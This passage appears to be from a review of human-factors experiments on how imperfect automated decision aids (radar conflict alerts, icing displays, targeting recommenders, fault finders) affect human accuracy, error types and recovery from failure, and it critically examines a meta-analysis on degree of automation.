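# Imperfect automated advice: how its reliability and level of automation change human decisions in simulated tasks

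## What the experiments vary and what they measure

An automated decision aid gives a person information, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the final decision to that person. Examples include conflict warnings in air traffic control, fault finders in power plants, and programs that mark suspicious areas on medical scans. These aids are usually right but sometimes wrong, so their users must decide case by case whether to follow them. Since about 1990, researchers in human factors (the field that studies how people work with machines) have studied this situation in the laboratory by giving people a simulated task and an aid that errs at a controlled rate. They compare the results with those of people who do the task without the aid. They want to know when an imperfect aid is better than none, and what happens when the aid is wrong.

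### A single trial

In an invented example, a participant watches two aircraft converge on a simulated radar screen and has twenty seconds to judge whether they will pass within five miles of each other. The aid displays the word "conflict" beside them. The participant can click on either aircraft to read its speed and heading, and then presses one of two keys to answer. The experimenter wrote the flight paths beforehand so that the aircraft would pass eight miles apart, and deliberately made the aid's message false.

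The experimenter knows the truth, so can score the aid and the person separately. Participants can check the raw data with one click, so following the false message is an avoidable mistake. The experimenter can also show the same two aircraft to another participant who has no aid, for comparison. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's 2007 targeting experiment has the same design, but its participants choose a military target.

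*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with the symbol for their own aircraft. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. The waypoints and gauges produced 100 events in all. Half the participants had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the other half worked without one. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and on six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka told the participants with the aid that it could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a disagreement knew to trust the instruments.

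### Reliability

Researchers vary the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct. If the radar aid labels 100 pairs of aircraft and gets 80 right, its reliability is 80%. Typically, one group of participants does the task with a more reliable aid and another does the same task with a less reliable one.

An aid's reliability figure depends on what is counted. Skitka reports that the flight aid was 94% reliable in announcing events and 94% reliable in giving correct directives, but over all 100 events it was right 88 times. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. An 80% reliable radar aid might raise twenty false alarms or miss twenty real conflicts, which place quite different demands on the person at the screen. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*,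 therefore compared an aid prone to misses, an aid prone to false alarms, a reliable aid and no aid.

Experiments also differ in what participants know about the aid's reliability. Some experimenters tell them the exact figure. Others, such as Skitka, say only that the aid can err, and others let participants learn how reliable it is from feedback after each trial.

Whether an aid's advice is correct sometimes depends on a value judgment. A prediction that two aircraft will pass within five miles of each other is either right or wrong. But whether to operate on a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain depends partly on how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with an untreated illness, and a sensible doctor might weigh those two outcomes differently from the aid. Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the values in advance, for instance with a points system that makes one action the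 best.

### Levels and stages

The second variable is how much of the work the aid takes over. The usual starting point is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Later writers usually condense the original three-page table. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 up, the computer acts first. At level 7 it always reports afterwards what it did, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At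 level 10 it decides and acts without involving the person. Ordinary decision aids fall at levels 2 to 5, where nothing happens until a person chooses or approves it.

Nearly all of this scale concerns choosing an action and carrying it out, so it poorly fits an aid that only highlights a reading on a screen, even if the highlight strongly affects what the person does next. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

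Suppose a patient recovering from surgery develops a fever and a fast pulse overnight, and their blood pressure falls. The cause is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A hospital could automate any of the four stages of the response, to a small or large degree.

| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The monitor shows every reading, the most abnormal first | The monitor shows only the abnormal readings |
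| Analysing it | The system lists several possible diagnoses | The system names one diagnosis, sepsis |
| Choosing an action | The system lists the suitable treatments | The system names one antibiotic and a dose |
| Carrying it out | The infusion pump loads the dose and waits for a nurse to start it | The infusion pump delivers the dose by itself |

The stages are partly independent. A doctor can accept an automated diagnosis of sepsis and then choose the drug without help, or can enter their own diagnosis into a program that recommends treatments. But a system authorized to choose a treatment and carry it out must also control the pump.

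Most experiments on decision aids depend on the distinction between the second stage and the third. Information automation gathers, sorts or analyses data and leaves the choice of action to the person, while decision automation proposes or ranks actions. In the radar task, an aid that displays "conflict" is information automation, and one that displays "turn the northern aircraft left" is decision automation, even though both messages might come from the same calculation.

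### Combining stage and level into one ranking

To compare experiments that use different aids, researchers combine stage and level into a single ranking called the degree of automation. One aid ranks above another if it has a higher level at the same stage, works at a later stage at the same level, or is ahead on both. Many late-stage aids also do the earlier work. A program that recommends an antibiotic, for example, has often formed a diagnosis first. For these aids, researchers compare which stages are automated and at what level, so an aid that automates more stages at higher levels ranks above one that automates fewer stages at lower levels.

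A later stage and a higher level both count as more automation, so the method cannot rank two systems when one acts at a later stage and the other has a higher level. For example, a system that names a single diagnosis has a high level of automation at the second stage, while one that lists suitable treatments has a low level at the third.

Adding stage and level scores does not show which system is more automated. If the stages are numbered 1 to 4 and the levels 1 and 2, each system scores 4. But these numbers only give an order, and any others in the same order would be equally valid. If the levels are numbered 1 and 5, the diagnosis system scores 7 and the treatment system 4. If the levels stay at 1 and 2 but the stages are numbered 1, 2, 10 and 11, the diagnosis system scores 4 and the treatment system 11. Choosing between these results would require knowing how much a change in stage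 counts relative to a change in level, and nobody has a way to measure that. For the same reason, a higher degree of automation never means "twice as much" automation. Two aids can be ranked only when the two rules do not contradict each other.

### Why the average is not enough

An overall score mixes two situations that call for opposite behaviour. On trials where the aid is right, the person does well to follow it, and on the remaining trials the person does well to overrule it. If *r* is the aid's reliability, then

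overall accuracy = *r* × (accuracy when the aid is right) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when the aid is wrong).

When an aid is reliable, accuracy on the trials where it is wrong has little effect on a participant's overall score. Suppose an aid gives correct advice on 90 of 100 radar trials. A participant who copies it every time gets those 90 right and the other ten wrong. A participant who checks the flight data could also score 90, by getting 84 of the good-advice trials and six of the bad-advice trials right. Their overall scores are the same, so the scores don't show that only the second participant catches any of the aid's errors.

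Researchers report routine performance separately from failure performance. Routine performance is how well the person and the aid do together while the aid works correctly. Failure performance is how well the person does when the aid is wrong or stops working. Wrong advice tests whether the person notices the error. When the aid stops working, the person usually knows, and the test is whether they can still do the job by hand after a period of having help.

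Both figures are hard to interpret without a manual baseline, which is how well people do the same task without the aid. Suppose unaided participants get 80 of the 100 radar trials right, made up of 73 of the 90 on which the aid would have been correct and seven of the other ten. Compared with them, the participant who copies the aid gets 17 more of the 90 right but seven fewer of the ten, and the one who checks gets 11 more of the 90 right but one fewer of the ten. The baseline has to come from the same trials, because an experimenter may have put the wrong advice on unusually hard ones. If unaided people get only three of those ten right, a score of three with wrong advice is no evidence that the advice did harm.

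### Outcome measures

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and response time is how long each decision takes. The two need to be interpreted together, because a participant who copies the aid without looking at anything else will be very fast.

Many experiments add a second task. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, divides the field into single-task studies and dual-task studies, in which the aid helps with one task while the person also does another, such as a word search, a compass exercise or keeping a drifting cursor on target. One purpose of the second task is to make checking the aid against the raw data take time away from other work, as it would in a cockpit. The other is to test whether the aid frees up attention, in which case performance on the second task should rise.

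Researchers usually measure workload, the effort that a task demands, by asking participants about it. Skitka had participants rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as that the tasks were difficult or that it was hard to concentrate. Trust is measured with similar ratings, which record how far a person expects the aid to help. A person can rate an aid highly and still check everything it produces, so these ratings cannot replace a record of behaviour. Skitka also asked participants to estimate how often the aid had failed, which shows whether they judged its reliability accurately.

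The most direct measure of behaviour is the information a person samples before deciding. The software can log each click on the raw data, and an eye tracker can record where the person looks; Rovira and Parasuraman collected eye movements as well as trust ratings. These records show verification, which is checking the aid's output against the raw data before acting on it. Schuler calls this cross-checking and counts it separately from following the aid and going against it. Some experimenters also measure situation awareness, a person's knowledge of the current state of the task and where it is heading. A common method is to freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask the person what was on it.

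### Errors, misuse and disuse

Wrong advice can lead a person into two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it, as when two aircraft are on course to pass too close, no warning appears, and the participant does nothing. A commission error is following wrong advice, for example, when the participant in the invented trial reports a conflict that does not exist. Skitka's definition of a commission error includes both failing to look at the other evidence and seeing that it contradicts the aid but following the aid anyway. The final answer is the same in both cases, which is one reason to record which evidence people check.

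The way experimenters score these errors affects how many they count. Skitka counted an omission only when a participant made no response, reasoning that even pressing a wrong button showed that the person had noticed something. Any response that matched the false directive counted as a commission error. The unaided group faced the same six unannounced events, which provided a direct baseline for omissions but not for commission errors, because a person without an aid has no directive to follow. In a two-choice task like the radar example, experimenters can partly substitute for the missing baseline by counting how many unaided participants call the same pair of aircraft a conflict.

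Two further terms, misuse and disuse, describe a person's general habit of use. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underuse. (They also used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people who do it.) *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, applies misuse and disuse to automated aids. Judging whether someone relies on an aid too much or too little requires a reference point, and Schuler describes using the person's own accuracy. Trusting an aid that is less accurate than oneself is then misuse, and distrusting one that is more accurate is disuse.

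By that standard, a commission error does not prove misuse. Suppose the radar participant is right 80% of the time alone, the aid is right 90% of the time, and the participant cannot check the flight data. Following the aid on every trial is then better than ignoring it, even though it produces a commission or omission error each time the aid is wrong. Ignoring the aid would avoid all of those errors by definition, but it would lower the participant's accuracy to 80%. Misuse is easier to show when checking was possible and took little effort. Skitka's participants could check the aid against instruments they knew to be accurate, but looking at the gauges took attention away from a joystick task that ran the whole time.

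## Information or a recommendation: what happens when the aid is wrong

Experiments since 1990 have mostly found that people cope better with an aid's error when it is wrong information ("conflict") than when it is a wrong recommendation ("turn the northern aircraft left"). But the experiments are small, and one attempt to repeat a central result failed.

### Aircraft identification and icing

Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared information with recommendations in an air-defence task, in which participants identified aircraft and engaged the hostile ones with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw status information, some saw a recommendation about the aircraft's identity, and some saw both. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, report that the aid's errors did more harm to participants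 who had a recommendation than to those who had only status information and had to decide for themselves.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied the same question with professional pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. The right response to ice depends on where it is. If ice makes the wings stall (lose lift), the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If ice makes the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) stall, the pilot should pull back on the controls and raise the flaps. Each response can make the other problem worse. Pilots can also have trouble telling which problem they have. In *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed 386 regional airline pilots, and 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, although a pilot cannot always see the tailplane.

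Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed what to do about it. The displays were right 70% of the time. The experimenters counted stalls and early buffets, the shaking that warns of a stall.

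| | No aid | Accurate aid | Inaccurate aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 30% | 18% | 89% |
| Early buffets | 21% | 8% | 74% |

Accurate advice lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points, to 18%, while inaccurate advice raised it by 59 points, to 89%. If those rates held on every approach, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall on about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), compared with 30% for pilots with no aid.

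The table combines the two displays, so it shows how much harm wrong advice did but not whether the harm differed between them. When Sarter and Schroeder separated the displays, they found that wrong advice from either one left pilots worse off than they were with no aid. The harm was greater with the command display, and also greater when the pilots were unfamiliar with the icing condition.

It makes sense that wrong status information was harmful too. The status display automates only the analysis stage, but in this task the analysis largely determines the action. A pilot who believes the ice is on the tailplane has only one sensible response, so a display that shows the wrong location leads to the wrong action almost as directly as a wrong command does.

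Both experiments kept the aid's reliability fixed, so neither could show whether the effect of a wrong recommendation depends on how often the aid is right.

### The targeting experiment

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared one information aid with three decision aids at two levels of reliability. Their 18 participants did a "sensor to shooter" task, which simulates the step between locating enemy units and attacking them. A map showed enemy units, friendly battalions, friendly artillery and a headquarters. Participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the friendly unit that should attack it.

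Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used the task again and gave its rules in full. Only artillery could attack, and only if the enemy was within 20 kilometres. The closest pair of artillery and enemy units had priority, and if two distances were equal, the participant had to choose the unit nearer to headquarters. The map contained everything participants needed to find the right answer, but they had only ten seconds to choose from 18 possible pairs, made up of three enemy units and six artillery units.

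Suppose artillery unit A3 is eight kilometres from both enemy units E1 and E2, no other pair is closer, and E2 is nearer to headquarters than E1. The right answer is E2–A3. The four aids in the 2007 experiment would present this situation differently.

| Aid | What it displayed | In the example, if the aid is right |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The possible pairs, with details such as the distance between the units and their distance from headquarters | E1–A3 and E2–A3 appear among the other pairs, both at eight kilometres |
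| Decision, low level | All the possible pairs in order of priority | E2–A3 is at the top of the full list |
| Decision, medium level | The best three pairs | E2–A3 is at the top of a list of three |
| Decision, high level | The best pair | Only E2–A3 appears |

The information aid and the low-level decision aid were similar in that both listed the possible pairs, but only the decision aid ranked them.

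Each aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When the advice was correct, participants made more accurate decisions than they did unaided. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that decision aids improved accuracy more than the information aid did, and that the improvement grew as the aid narrowed the choice from a full ranking to three pairs and then to one. Correct decision aids also made participants significantly faster, which matters when the enemy may move.

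When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 89% unaided to about 70%. Participants must still have overruled the high-level aid on most of these trials, because copying its wrong recommendation would always have produced an error. If an aid is right 80% of the time, someone who scores 70% when it is wrong has to score about 94% when it is right to match the 89% they would get alone.

The difference between the two kinds of aid depended on reliability. At 80% reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy more with each of the three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60%, it reduced accuracy with both kinds. Parasuraman, an author of the original paper, wrote a summary with Barnes and Cosenzo that says only decision automation reduced accuracy when it was wrong. The summary omits the 60% result, so a designer who read only the summary might conclude that an information aid is safe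 however often it is wrong.

Researchers also tested whether task length matters, using a battlefield simulation in sessions of 10 or 30 minutes. Unreliable decision automation reduced accuracy more than unreliable information automation did in both the shorter and longer sessions. It also slowed responses more, but only in the longer sessions. Participants reported more stress in the longer sessions with automation. Ten-minute tests might therefore underestimate how much a faulty decision aid impairs the performance of someone who uses it for a whole shift.

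The 2012 experiment was larger, with 100 young adults, but it tested only an aid that recommended a single pair. Participants did 50 trials without the aid, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with an aid that was right 80% of the time. They averaged about 83% correct alone, 94% with the perfect aid and 89% with the imperfect one. In the last 200 trials, they were less accurate on the 40 with wrong advice than on the 160 with correct advice.

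The imperfect aid seems to have helped people overall, even though its errors misled them. The order of the trials makes the size of the benefit uncertain. Everyone did the unaided trials first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. Everyone also used the imperfect aid right after 50 perfect recommendations, which may have made them more trusting. The first error after such a run may also mislead people more than later errors do, and an average over 40 trials would hide this.

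### Why a recommendation might do more harm

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain the difference by what each kind of aid leaves the person to do. An information aid gives facts about the options without ranking them, so the person still has to compare them and may notice that something is wrong while doing so. A decision aid has already compared the options and recommends one. The person can check the recommendation against the map, but can also answer by pressing the key without looking. Parasuraman and colleagues add that people with a decision aid may stop looking for options it has not offered.

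Checking a recommendation can also take more work than it appears to. To be sure that E2–A3 is the best choice, a participant has to check that none of the other 17 pairs is better, which is nearly the whole original task. In the 2012 experiment, participants could click an "Information" button to see the distances between the recommended enemy unit, the recommended artillery unit and headquarters. They could use these distances to catch a recommendation that was out of range, but they had to go back to the map to find out whether another pair was closer.

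If this explanation is right, people should accept recommendations more readily from a more reliable aid. The 2007 experiment fits this prediction, because wrong recommendations did more harm in the 80% condition than in the 60% condition. Participants have good reason to do the task themselves when the aid is wrong two times in five, but when it is wrong only one time in five, checking is unnecessary more often and they may stop doing it.

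The explanation accounts less well for the information aid, which did lower accuracy in the 60% condition. Participants who had to compare the options themselves could still choose wrongly if the figures were false, and careful reasoning would not correct the mistake unless they also checked the figures against the map. Leaving the decision to the person protects much less against bad data than against a bad choice by the aid.

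The low-level decision aid listed all the possible pairs, yet wrong advice still lowered accuracy sharply. An aid can therefore do harm without hiding the alternatives, and it may be enough to put one option at the top of the list.

Participants in the 2012 experiment took longer to decide when the recommendation was wrong, which suggests that they did not simply accept whatever appeared on the screen. If they had never looked at the map, they could not have known which recommendations were wrong and should have answered equally fast either way. On at least some of those trials, they must have looked at the map and seen a problem, which is consistent with how often participants in the 2007 experiment overruled bad advice. Some may then have followed the aid anyway, which Skitka's definition of a commission error also covers. Others may have rejected the recommendation and picked a different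 wrong pair, or run out of time. An accuracy score cannot distinguish these errors from each other or from those made by accepting a recommendation without looking at the map.

Some evidence suggests that checking helped. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues had chosen two groups of 50 participants by their variants of a gene that affects the balance of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemical messengers in the brain. One group had variants linked to low activity of the enzyme that the gene encodes, and the other had variants linked to high activity. The low-activity group checked recommendations more often and made more accurate decisions when the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the two groups did equally well.

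With the imperfect aid, the low-activity group scored 89.9% overall and the high-activity group 87.6%. If the groups were equally accurate when the advice was correct, the whole 2.3-point gap came from the fifth of trials on which it was wrong, and the gap on those trials would have been about 11 or 12 points. The genetic finding should be treated with caution, because links between single genes and behaviour found in samples of this size have often failed to replicate. The experimenters also did not assign anyone to check more or less, so the groups may have differed in some other way that explains the difference in accuracy.

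The explanation also implies that people who can keep more facts in mind should benefit more from an information aid, because its users have to make the comparison themselves. Later researchers did find that participants with greater working memory made more accurate decisions when they used information automation, but not when they used decision automation.

### How far the contrast holds

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots icing problems like those in the 2001 experiment, mainly to test a display of the aid's confidence. They also compared status and command displays again, but did not reproduce the earlier difference. The difference may still exist, but the original estimate came from groups of nine pilots, small enough that two or three people unusually ready to follow instructions could noticeably change the average. One would also expect a small difference in icing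 problems, because the location of the ice largely determines the response.

The targeting experiment had only 18 participants, and only a fifth of the trials in the 80% condition had wrong advice, so a moderate loss of accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The experiment therefore provides little support for the claim that wrong information did no harm in that condition. In the direct comparison, however, the decision aids did significantly worse than the information aid, so it is reasonable to conclude that wrong recommendations were more harmful than wrong information in this task at 80% reliability.

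Errors are also hard to compare across aids, because two aids can both be 80% reliable while the errors of one are much more likely to change the decision. A wrong recommendation from the high-level aid is always a wrong answer, but the best pair can still look best when a distance in a list of pairs is wrong. For example, if one pair is eight kilometres apart and another is fifteen, listing the second distance as twelve does not change which pair looks better. Some of the apparent safety of information aids may come from this difference rather than from how people use them. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to match the errors, so that a participant who believed the false information would choose the same wrong pair that the other aid recommends.

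Information can also do harm by directing attention to the wrong place. When a person searches a screen for a target among other objects, a cue that marks one area leaves the decision to them but affects where they look first. If the target is elsewhere, they may run out of time before reaching it, or stop searching after examining the marked area. A hospital monitor that shows only the readings it classes as abnormal carries a similar risk, because a nurse cannot easily question a reading that is not on the screen. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo's explanation depends on information automation leaving the raw data in view. This was true of the targeting task, where the map stayed on the screen, but it is not true of every aid that gives information without recommending an action.

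Rovira and colleagues advise designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable decision automation to provide information automation instead, or other tools that let people inspect and analyse the raw data. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would allow decision automation in high-risk work, but only at a moderate level that leaves room for the operator's input. The targeting results give little support to this proposal. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy at all three levels of decision automation, including the full ranked list, and the lower levels helped less when the advice was right. Replacing one recommendation with a list of three would therefore lose some of the benefit without clearly reducing the harm.

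Bragg and colleagues argue that the choice between a command display and a status display should depend on the situation. If a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, they think a command display may be better, even though it will sometimes prompt the wrong action, because the pilot doesn't have to work out a response from a diagnosis. They prefer a status display if there is more time or if a wrong action would have very severe consequences. In a stall caused by ice, the pilot has to act at once and the wrong recovery can be fatal, so the two criteria conflict. The choice then also depends on how often each display would be wrong and how much time the pilot would lose by working out the response alone.

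## More automation: better routine performance, worse recovery from failure

The harm done by wrong commands and wrong target recommendations fits a broader prediction about automation. The more of a task an aid takes over, the better people should perform while it works and the worse they should perform when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

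They explain the effect mainly by where people direct their attention. An aid that does more leaves the person with less to do, so workload should fall and performance on other tasks should rise. But someone who turns to other tasks looks at the automated one less often and loses situation awareness. If the aid then stops, that person has to work out what state the system is in before acting. Choosing each action themselves may also help people, because they remember what they produce better than what they only read.

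### Turning 18 experiments into ranks

Wickens and colleagues rely on a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped to write. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Most meta-analyses average effect sizes, such as how many percentage points an aid adds to accuracy, but few of the original papers reported them, so the meta-analysts used ranks. They ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom, and separately by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank.

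They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. Suppose an experiment has three conditions: no aid, an aid that names a fault, and an aid that names the fault and the repair. These make three pairs. A pair agrees if the more automated condition has better performance and disagrees if it has worse. Without ties, tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total.

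| Result of the experiment | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Tied pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step up in automation improves performance | 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The repair aid beats the other two conditions, which tie | 2 | 0 | 1 | +.82 |
| The fault aid is best, then the repair aid, then no aid | 2 | 1 | 0 | +.33 |
| No significant differences | 0 | 0 | 3 | Scored as 0 |
| Each step up in automation worsens performance | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |

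The second row needs a correction for ties. Three pairs differ in automation but only two differ in performance, so the divisor is the square root of 3 × 2, about 2.45, and tau is 2 ÷ 2.45.

This method ignores effect size. An aid that raises accuracy by two points scores the same +1 as one that raises it by thirty, provided both differences are significant. A large effect in a very small experiment may score 0 because it is not significant.

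Averaged across experiments, the scores moved in the predicted directions:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.34 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

Only the first of the four results, on routine performance, is secure. The meta-analysts used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. With ordinary two-tailed tests, the other three results would not be significant at the 5% level.

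The published p-value of .056 overstates the evidence that more automation reduces workload. The t statistic reported with it, −1.284 from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about .11. Workload fell with more automation in six of those experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

The meta-analysis also covered performance on a second task while the aid worked. It gives the average as +.03 in the text and +.291 in the table. The table is correct, since the eight individual scores average .29, but five of the eight are zero. More automation may free up attention without people using it to do better at something else.

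Even if all these directions are right, a designer cannot use them alone to choose an aid. The choice depends on the size of the gain, the size of the loss and how often the aid fails, and ranks include none of these. Suppose a more automated fault finder saves five seconds on each of 99 faults but breaks down on the hundredth, which then takes an extra minute. It saves more than seven minutes overall. That makes it the better choice if delay is merely inconvenient, but not if a minute's delay can kill someone.

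### What counted as failure

In the meta-analysis, return to manual control means that the aid has broken down completely and the person must take over its work. When participants followed a wrong recommendation or missed a problem that the aid had not reported, the meta-analysts classified the error separately, as a sign of poor situation awareness. This is questionable because a person can notice that the instruments contradict the aid and follow the aid anyway.

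The −.34 therefore estimates what people lose when the aid disappears, and does not directly measure what happens when it misleads them. The −.29 for situation awareness also leaves out some of the best evidence on wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment supplies only a routine score of +1, and the targeting experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman supplies no score for return to manual control or for situation awareness. Wrong advice did serious harm in both experiments, but they count in the meta-analysis mainly as evidence that automation helps.

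The meta-analysts then looked at six experiments that compared aids that analyse information with aids that select an action. The trade-off looked much steeper in these experiments, with averages of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return to manual control. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failure when an aid chooses actions for them.

But only two of the six experiments measured return to manual control. The score was −.82 for Manzey and colleagues (2012) and −1 for an experiment on sleep loss published in 2011. Both experiments came from one laboratory in Berlin, where two of the meta-analysts also worked. A −.90 that depends on two experiments from one laboratory is weak support for a general boundary. The +.68 also doesn't match the six routine scores in the table, which average +.74, but the difference is too small to matter much.

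### Losing the aid after a night without sleep

In the sleep-loss experiment, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that controlled oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide in a cabin. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. They also had to record carbon dioxide readings and respond to a connection check.

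Half the students had an aid that named the fault and left the response to them. The other half had an aid that also carried out every step of the response if the student confirmed. Each student worked one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. A session had five 40-minute blocks, and the aid was available only in the middle three, so the last block tested how well students coped without it.

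Both aids helped. Students ordered the correct repair on the first try for 92% of faults in the opening manual block and for more than 98% with an aid. The more automated aid was also better at keeping oxygen within its limits. Students with that aid found faults as fast at night as by day, while those with the simpler aid were slower at night in their first block with it but improved later.

The advantage reversed when students had to work without the aid. Those who had used the more automated aid had more trouble working by hand at night than by day, while those who had used the simpler one did not. The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern, but the evidence here was borderline. The relevant statistical interaction had a p-value of .05 for the time taken to identify faults and just under .09 for the time oxygen spent out of range. The meta-analysis nevertheless gives the experiment −1,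 the worst possible score. The second session had the same structure as the first, so students could probably expect the final manual block, unlike an operator whose aid suddenly fails.

The researchers had the aid give its first and only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night. The students working at night were tired and had been checking the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, perhaps because they did not trust themselves. The degree of automation made no detectable difference to who followed the wrong diagnosis, but with only eight students per aid in each session, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

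In the same experiment, participants seemed to have more trouble coping with the loss of the more automated aid, but they were no more likely to accept its wrong diagnosis. This may be because both aids presented the diagnosis in the same way. The extra automation came afterward, when the aid carried out the repair.

### Which part of the task the aid takes over

An older experiment suggests that ranking automation only from less to more hides some important differences. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people did the task while the computer handled different combinations of these functions, and sometimes the automation failed.

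Automating implementation helped performance most in normal operation, but taking people out of implementation made recovery worse when the automation failed, a trade-off known as the lumberjack pattern. Automating the selection of options lowered the workload people reported and improved their situation awareness, but it improved performance only slightly. When a person and a computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone.

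The meta-analysis reduces the effect on recovery in this experiment to a tau of +.025, which is practically zero. A designer who saw only that number would conclude that automation did not harm recovery here, but Endsley and Kaber found that automating a particular function did. Their result also fits poorly with the supposed boundary at action selection, because the harm came from automating the step after it.

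### Two air traffic experiments from 2025

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. One group had a lower-degree aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so participants still had to decide which ones to separate. The other group had a system that went beyond a decision aid. It found conflicts and resolved them itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher.

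Each participant worked through three half-hour scenarios containing 30 conflicts. In both groups the automation handled 24 correctly and missed the same six, which participants had to find and resolve themselves. The two groups caught similar shares of the missed conflicts, but the group with the higher-degree system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve those they caught. That group had mostly been watching the system judge pairs of aircraft, while participants with the lower-degree aid had been judging pairs themselves throughout.

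This is good evidence that more automation can slow recovery, and the sample was large enough to detect a moderate difference. But Griffiths and colleagues did not measure routine conflict detection, so the study covers only half of the trade-off. They also did not measure situation awareness, so they could not test whether its loss explained the delay.

When participants rated their workload above their own average, they were then less likely to catch a conflict that the automation had missed. Each extra point on the ten-point scale reduced the odds of catching it by a factor of 1.75. This casts some doubt on the usual explanation that people miss failures because automation leaves them with too little to do, since they should then do better when they are busier. Higher-degree automation may still lead some people to stop paying attention, but overload seems to have been the greater danger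 in this task.

Researchers at the same university then tested a single failure, which is closer to what happens with a very reliable system. They gave 192 participants the highlighting aid, the automatic system or both. Participants with only the highlighting aid missed the conflict on which the aid failed more often than those with only the automatic system, by 42 percentage points. On this measure, failure of the less automated aid was worse, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The researchers think that participants had come to rely on the highlighting to decide where to look, so they paid little attention to a pair without it.

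Having both kinds of automation helped only if one of them kept working. When the automatic system failed but the highlighting did not, participants with both found the conflict 23.6 seconds faster than those with the automatic system alone, and their miss rate was eight percentage points lower. When both failed, their miss rate was 15 points higher. A second aid is a useful backup only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. If both depend on the same faulty radar data, for example, they may both be wrong even when they agree.

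The first experiment may have missed this problem because its automation failed six times. By the second or third unhighlighted conflict, participants had good reason to search the rest of the screen. Experiments with repeated failures can make an aid look safer than it would be for someone who has never seen it fail.

### The dispute over professional crews

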